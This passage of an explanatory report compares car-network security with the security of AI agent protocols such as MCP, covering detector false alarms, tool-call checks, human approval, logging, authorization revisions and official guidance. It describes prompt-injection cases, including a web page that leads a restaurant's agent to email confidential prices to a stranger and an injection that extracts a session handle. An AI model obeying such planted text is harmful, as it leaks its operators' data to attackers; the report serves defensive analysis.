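On recordings from a Kia, the same detector had a balanced accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing. Its other scores there match those of a program that labels everything as an attack, which would mean a false-alarm rate of 100%. The Kia dataset has known faults, including errors in the documented attack times, but these don't fully explain the result. Another detector scored 89% on the Kia and only 57% on the Volvo.

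Koltai and colleagues deliberately did little tuning for each car. A manufacturer that knows its own messages would probably do better by adapting a detector to each model. But a buyer can't infer from one good published result that a detector will work in a different car.

Even a very low false-alarm rate can be too high for a car. *can-fp* (2024), a conference paper on false alarms, estimates that a car's network carries millions of messages every ten minutes. A rate of one in 100,000 would produce about ten false alarms in that time. A rate of 0.38% would produce about 3,800 for every million messages, if the detector judged each message separately.

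Drivers would soon ignore so many warnings. Balasubramaniam and Nam (2026) warn in *Lightweight and Explainable Anomaly Detection in CAN Bus Traffic* that false alarms could also disrupt normal driving if the car responded automatically, for example by switching off a feature. But some false alarms matter less. *can-fp* found that many occur during real attacks, when a detector flags genuine messages mixed in with the forged ones. These alarms are still useful, because the car often needs to know only that an attack is under way.

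### Checking the arguments of a tool call

A tool call is easier to check than a paragraph of text because its values, or arguments, have names and types. The restaurant's ordering tool might accept only a product from a fixed list, a quantity between 1 and 50 kilograms and a delivery date within the next two weeks. If the orchestrator enters the quantity in grams instead of kilograms and sends 12,000, the tool can reject the order.

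The NSA recommends checking every call for missing fields, excessive sizes and values outside the expected range. It also recommends checking whether the values are appropriate for where the program will use them. In its example of an agent that does mathematics, an attacker could manipulate a secondary field called "context" to make the program read or write files. The problem and the answer would both look valid, so a check on those fields alone would miss the attack.

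Such checks would not have stopped the orchestrator from emailing the restaurant's prices to a stranger, because the address had the right format and the tool could not check whether the email fitted the task.

The restaurant's own AI application can check this better because it has the manager's original request. The manager asked for a summary to go to the chef, so the application has no reason to email anyone else. PACE, the defence that turns a user's request into a list of permitted effects, automates this comparison. The fish supplier can't see the manager's request, but it can compare an order with the customer's account and earlier purchases.

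### Why free text has no normal range

A CAN detector can learn that a speed message arrives 100 times a second and that its value changes gradually. Messages between agents lack this regularity. The restaurant's orchestrator might send the supplier nothing for three days and then exchange a dozen messages in a minute because the salmon has run out. Even identical requests can lead to different messages. The NSA describes two travel assistants that receive the same request, but only one connects it with an earlier email about holiday plans.

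A message's wording has no minimum or maximum either. An operator can limit the length of messages, block certain phrases and cap the number of messages per minute, all of which the NSA recommends. These limits would catch some crude attacks, but not a supplier's request to include current stock levels "so that we can plan the delivery", which is short, polite and free of suspicious words. Whether that request is harmful depends on what the restaurant wants to keep private.

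Structured arguments partly solve this problem because an operator can compare them with past values. If the restaurant usually orders 8 to 15 kilograms of salmon twice a week, 20 orders in an hour would stand out, as would an order for 45 kilograms, even though the tool would accept it. But unusual orders can be genuine, for example before a wedding, and a harmful order can look normal, such as one for 12 kilograms from a dishonest supplier. Many tools also accept free text, such as the body of an email, and an operator can't infer much from past emails about what the next one should contain.

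One advantage agents have over cars is that they send far fewer messages. If the restaurant's agents make 200 tool calls a day and a detector wrongly flags 1% of them, the manager has two false alarms a day to check. The same rate in a car would produce 10,000 false alarms for every million messages. A detector that is useless on a CAN bus might therefore be good enough for a small agent system, though perhaps not for a company whose agents make millions of calls.

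### Human approval

For serious actions, such as paying money, deleting files or sending confidential information, the receiver can wait for a person to approve the call. That person has knowledge that no tool has. The manager knows that only the chef should get the price comparison, and would probably notice a second email to an unfamiliar address.

Whether a manager can catch an agent's bad action depends on what the approval request shows. A request to send an email should include the recipient and the full text, because "send email" alone gives the manager no reason to refuse. It should show the values the tool will use, not the model's description of them, since the model may have read hostile text. For the same reason, the builder should fix the list of actions that need approval instead of leaving the choice to the model. The list should be short enough that people keep reading the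 requests.

The NSA found gaps in how MCP systems handle approval. Many ask for the user's approval before connecting to an account and again before acting, but some don't support building in such approvals. Where approval exists, it often doesn't cover later changes to a server, a problem that a register of approved tool definitions addresses. The NSA quotes MCP's own documentation, which acknowledges that MCP cannot enforce its security principles "at the protocol level", so whoever builds the application has to enforce them.

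### Logs that follow a request

MCP's specification gives basic guidance on logging but leaves the details to implementers. The NSA found that, as a result, many implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data. A minimal log of the restaurant's leak might show that the email tool ran successfully twice that morning, but it would not show who received the emails or why the orchestrator sent a second one.

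The NSA recommends recording every tool and model call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. If every component also recorded the same identifier for the manager's request, an investigator could follow the request from one component to the next. The outside address would first appear in the text of a web page, then in the research agent's summary and finally in the call to the email tool. The investigator could then block the page and look for other tasks in which an agent had read it.

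Tracing a request is harder when it passes between companies. The restaurant can record what it sent to the supplier's agent and what came back, but the supplier controls the records of what happened in between. Detailed logs also contain the confidential prices and customer data that the tools handled, so the operator has to protect them as carefully as the original files.

A log helps during an attack only if a person or program checks it in time. The NSA advises connecting MCP logs to an organisation's existing security monitoring, which can flag unexpected tool calls. It also recommends detecting malformed requests, repeated requests and failed authorisation, the kinds of refusal that the Jeep never reported.

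*Where You Inject Matters* found that agents that resist a prompt injection usually just ignore it. Failed injections are therefore harder to record, because an ignored instruction produces no rejected call or error message. Unless the agent flags the text, the operator may not learn that the web page contains an injection, and the attacker can reword the instruction and wait for the agent's next visit.

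## How security was added after release in each field

Carmakers and agent developers both added most of their protections after people had started using the channels. Governments made carmakers meet security requirements before they could sell a car. The maintainers of MCP revised its authorization rules four times in 20 months, but each operator decides whether to adopt them.

### From the Jeep recall to UN Regulation 155

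The 2015 recall dealt with one fault in cars already on the road. Regulators outside the United States later set requirements that carmakers must meet before selling a vehicle. The main one is UN Regulation No. 155, which took effect in January 2021. It covers cars, vans, trucks and buses, as well as trailers with at least one ECU. In the EU it has applied to newly approved vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

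A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the procedures it uses to find and handle risks while developing, building and supporting its vehicles. It then needs approval for each vehicle type, for which it must assess the risks to that type, including those from suppliers' parts, and show how it has dealt with them. Under such a rule, Fiat Chrysler would have had to do this for Harman's radio before selling the Jeep. The manufacturer must also keep monitoring for attacks after the sale and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

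ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from August 2021, describes how engineers can identify what an attacker could damage, trace the routes an attack could take, rate the risks and decide what to do about each. The standard is voluntary, but carmakers can use it to show an approval authority that their procedures are sound.

Neither ISO/SAE 21434 nor Regulation 155 requires authentication codes on every CAN message. ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't prescribe any particular technology. An annex to Regulation 155 lists checking the authenticity and integrity of received messages as a defence against forgery, but manufacturers have to apply the listed measures only where they are relevant to a risk they have identified, and can use another suitable measure if the listed one doesn't fit. Under the annex, manufacturers need only consider ways to detect malicious messages on internal networks such as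 CAN. A carmaker could therefore probably gain approval with a strong gateway and few authenticated messages, if the authority accepted its reasoning.

Regulation 155 also does not require manufacturers to add protections to cars that people already own, so a car sold in the EU in 2015 may still have no secure gateway, authentication codes or attack detection. The United States does not apply the regulation, but NHTSA publishes voluntary advice on vehicle cybersecurity and can order a recall when it finds a safety defect. A recall suited the Jeep because a software update could close the open port. Adding sender checks to an old CAN bus through a recall would be much harder, since many ECUs might need replacing.

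Miller and Valasek returned to the subject in August 2025 with a keynote, *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack* (Miller and Valasek, 2025). The conference programme listed both as working for General Motors. In the abstract, they said they would cover what had changed in the industry and where they expected it to go. The abstract does not give their conclusions, so it does not show whether they think the new rules have worked.

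### MCP's authorization rules by version

MCP's rules changed much faster than those for cars.

| Version | Main change to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No framework, so each developer decided |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Logins move to a separate authorization server, and clients must name the server a token is for |
| November 2025 | A new recommended way for clients to identify themselves |
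| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorization server sent a reply, if the reply names one |

The new framework in the March 2025 revision made MCP servers responsible for logins and for issuing tokens, although the changelog describes it as comprehensive (Model Context Protocol, 2025). According to Aaron Parecki (2025), who took part in the later revisions, the June revision moved both jobs to a separate authorization server, which made MCP more compatible with the OAuth systems that companies already had. The June revision also introduced the rule that ties each token to one server, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

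The November change dealt with a step before the login, in which an authorization server must identify the program asking for access, even if it may never have dealt with that program before. Under the older method, dynamic client registration, programs could register themselves automatically, including an attacker's. The new method, recommended by Model Context Protocol (2025), has the program identify itself by a web address that its developer controls, which ties the program to a website, as a second note by Parecki (2025) explains.

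In July 2026 the maintainers deprecated the older method, which means it still works but new software should not adopt it. The newer method is still changing. The Model Context Protocol's list of changes for the next version already requires developers to follow a later draft of the standard it is based on.

Model Context Protocol (2025) described authorization as optional in the March 2025 rules, and no later version has changed this. However, Zhou and colleagues say OAuth 2.1 has been mandatory for connections over the web since March 2025, and SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports that the July version mandates it. The mistake is easy to make because the specification sets many strict rules for developers who use authorization but does not require them to use it.

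The July check has caused similar confusion. McCaffrey (2026), one of MCP's core maintainers, calls it mandatory in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* and credits it with preventing an entire class of attacks. But Model Context Protocol (2026) lists it among the minor changes, and authorization servers are only advised to include the name that clients have to check.

### How far deployed servers lag behind

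New versions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) reach developers quickly. The project reported that all four of its main software kits supported the July version on release day. Cloud platforms and tool vendors had working implementations within days, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*.

The kits also keep old systems working. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* explains that the official TypeScript kit can use either the July version or earlier ones. Deprecated features normally stay in the specification for at least 12 months, although the protocol allows removal after 90 days in exceptional cases. This compatibility prevents each revision from breaking agents that people rely on, but it also leaves operators with little reason to update old servers that still work.

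Dhamsania warns that servers from MCP's first year probably rely on outdated assumptions, but doesn't say how many do. The best evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tested 119 servers that used OAuth. They found at least one flaw in every server and confirmed 325 flaws in all.

On 114 of the servers, anyone could register a program and have the login system send its reply to any address they chose. An attacker could register their own address and send a user a link to the genuine login page. If the user approved the request, the attacker would receive a code they could exchange for an access token.

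A protection called PKCE can make a stolen code useless. The client creates a one-time secret when the login starts and has to present it to collect the token. But 81 of the 119 servers accepted logins without PKCE or with a weakened form of it.

Zhou and colleagues chose servers that supported dynamic client registration and that they could test from start to finish, so these servers were not a random sample. They excluded 316 others because strict company access controls blocked the tests, and those servers may well be better protected. Not every flaw means that a server has fallen behind. MCP had required clients to use PKCE since March 2025, more than a year before the paper appeared, so developers had had time to support it properly.

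Zhou and colleagues partly blame the speed of the revisions. They think many developers built just enough of the login process to make connections work and left out the security checks. If so, frequent changes to the rules have a drawback, because developers have to keep returning to work they thought they had finished.

Hosting companies may have more influence than the specification on whether servers require a login. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) reports June 2025 measurements of 76 servers that accepted connections. Of the 56 hosted by the company Smithery, 53 required a login and the other three failed to connect properly. Of the 20 hosted elsewhere, ten required a login and seven were open to anyone.

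The sample is small and old, and Sohail acknowledges that more careful developers may have chosen Smithery. A simpler explanation is that Smithery puts its own login system in front of every server it hosts. This default protects servers whose developers never thought about authentication. It also makes outside inspection harder, since a researcher or customer without an account can't check the tools' descriptions for hostile instructions.

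### Guidance from the NSA, OWASP and NIST

NSA (2026) announced its guidance on 20 May 2026, the day before MCP's maintainers locked the release candidate for July, so the guidance covers the November 2025 version. Its main argument is that people adopted MCP faster than anyone developed its security, so safety depends on how carefully each organisation implements it.

The NSA lists eight areas of concern: access control, user approval, tokens, misconfiguration, missing logs, data formats that can carry hidden code or instructions, implementations that interpret the same message differently, and attackers who exhaust a server with resource-heavy requests.

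It then makes nine recommendations. Six cover how a system is designed and run: separating data into zones, checking the values in tool calls, sandboxing tools, signing messages, filtering outputs and keeping logs. The other three cover upkeep. It advises organisations to choose projects that are still maintained, since many popular MCP servers have been abandoned, and to keep an inventory of their agents and tools, with versions and known flaws. It also advises them to scan their networks for unapproved servers, since they can't update a server they don't know they have.

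The July revision of MCP addressed some of the NSA's concerns. The NSA's guidance had warned that MCP let servers make requests of clients, reversing the usual arrangement. According to Model Context Protocol, a server may now ask a user for something only while handling a request from that user's client. The revision also standardised the labels that let an investigator trace a request through several programs. But it didn't make authorization compulsory, and its changelog mentions neither message signatures nor role-based permissions. Most of the NSA's recommendations therefore still apply.

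OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, covers agents' message channels more directly. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025, includes "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication", an entry on messages that attackers can intercept, forge, alter or replay. The remedies include having both agents authenticate themselves and sign their messages. Of these documents, the Top 10 comes closest to describing what went wrong in the Jeep. OWASP also has a list for MCP, which ranks mismanaged tokens and exposed secrets first, as Dhamsania notes.

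The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. In it, the centre proposed a project to show how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents, and asked for comments.

None of these documents binds agent developers in general. The NSA wrote its guidance partly for national security systems and defence contractors, but only as recommendations. OWASP has no legal authority, and a NIST concept paper creates no duties. A customer could still make any of this advice binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

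### The dispute over the July 2026 revision

Before July 2026, an MCP client opened a session with a server and included the session's identifier in each later request. The July revision removed these sessions. If a server needs to remember something between requests, it now creates an identifier called a handle, which the model passes back in its next call. For example, a fish supplier's ordering tool might return a handle for a new basket, and the restaurant's model would include it when adding 12 kilograms of salmon.

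Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision moves security enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines they manage. Kale, who builds agent systems that use MCP, notes that a handle is ordinary text in the model's conversation. A prompt injection might get the model to reveal the handle, and an attacker could then use the basket it identifies.

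The security company Akamai made a similar criticism of the release candidate in June, warning that attackers could tamper with information the client now holds, according to SC Media. Akamai also saw a risk in how each request now names its tool in a header outside the main message, which lets a gateway apply its rules without reading the rest. An attacker could put a harmless tool's name in the header and a dangerous one in the message. Under the specification, servers are supposed to reject requests where the two names differ, but this protects only servers whose developers have implemented the check.

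The maintainers removed sessions mainly to make large systems easier to run. A session tied each client to one copy of a server, unless all the copies shared a store of session data. McCaffrey writes that large deployments had repeatedly run into this problem. Now any copy can answer any request, as on an ordinary website, and a company can add copies when demand rises. The maintainers also consider it an advantage that handles are visible, because a model can pass them from one tool to another and reason about them, but Kale objects to this visibility.

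Both sides agree that developers have more to do. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, tells server teams that they can no longer rely on the protocol to maintain the session. The critics may overstate what has been lost. The NSA had already complained that MCP did not define how to associate a session with an identity, so the old sessions did not prove who was calling either.

Anyone who learns the handle can change the order unless the supplier's tool also checks that the caller's token belongs to the restaurant. That check can't stop a prompt injection from making the restaurant's own agent change the basket, but the same attack would have worked with sessions.

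### Who can compel a fix

Regulation 155 did not cover every new vehicle in the EU until nine years after the Jeep demonstration, whereas MCP had an authorization framework four months after its launch. Developers can also update agent software remotely, without mailing USB drives to its owners. ServiceNow, for example, fixed the BodySnatcher flaw within a week for most of the installations it hosts.

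However, a rule or patch still has to be applied after it is written. After Fiat Chrysler agreed to the recall, it was responsible for a known list of vehicles, and nearly all of them had the remedy within two years. Nobody has such a list for MCP servers. Zhou and colleagues had to report the flaws they found to each vendor separately, and so did the researcher who found the same mistake at Google, JPMorgan and three other organisations. An operator who ignores such a report may face no consequences until someone exploits the flaw.

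Responsibility for the repair is also harder to assign. If the restaurant's assistant emails confidential prices to a stranger, the fault might be in the model, the application, the research agent or the email tool, each from a different company. The restaurant chose to combine them and may be the only party that knows the whole arrangement, but it is probably the least able to fix the fault. Regulation 155 avoids this problem by making the manufacturer responsible for the complete vehicle.

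No regulator has a recall system designed for AI agents. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may fill part of this gap, since it will let authorities order unsafe software products off the market. Its main requirements are due to apply from December 2027. They are unlikely to cover every MCP server, because the act largely exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and many organisations build servers for their own use.

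Until then, the companies that many operators depend on have the most practical power. A hosting platform can require a login for every server it runs, as Smithery does. The makers of popular AI applications could block connections to remote servers without authentication, although they would have to exempt servers meant to be open to everyone. These companies can act within days and reach thousands of servers at once, but no law requires them to act, and an operator who dislikes the new rule can move to a competitor.
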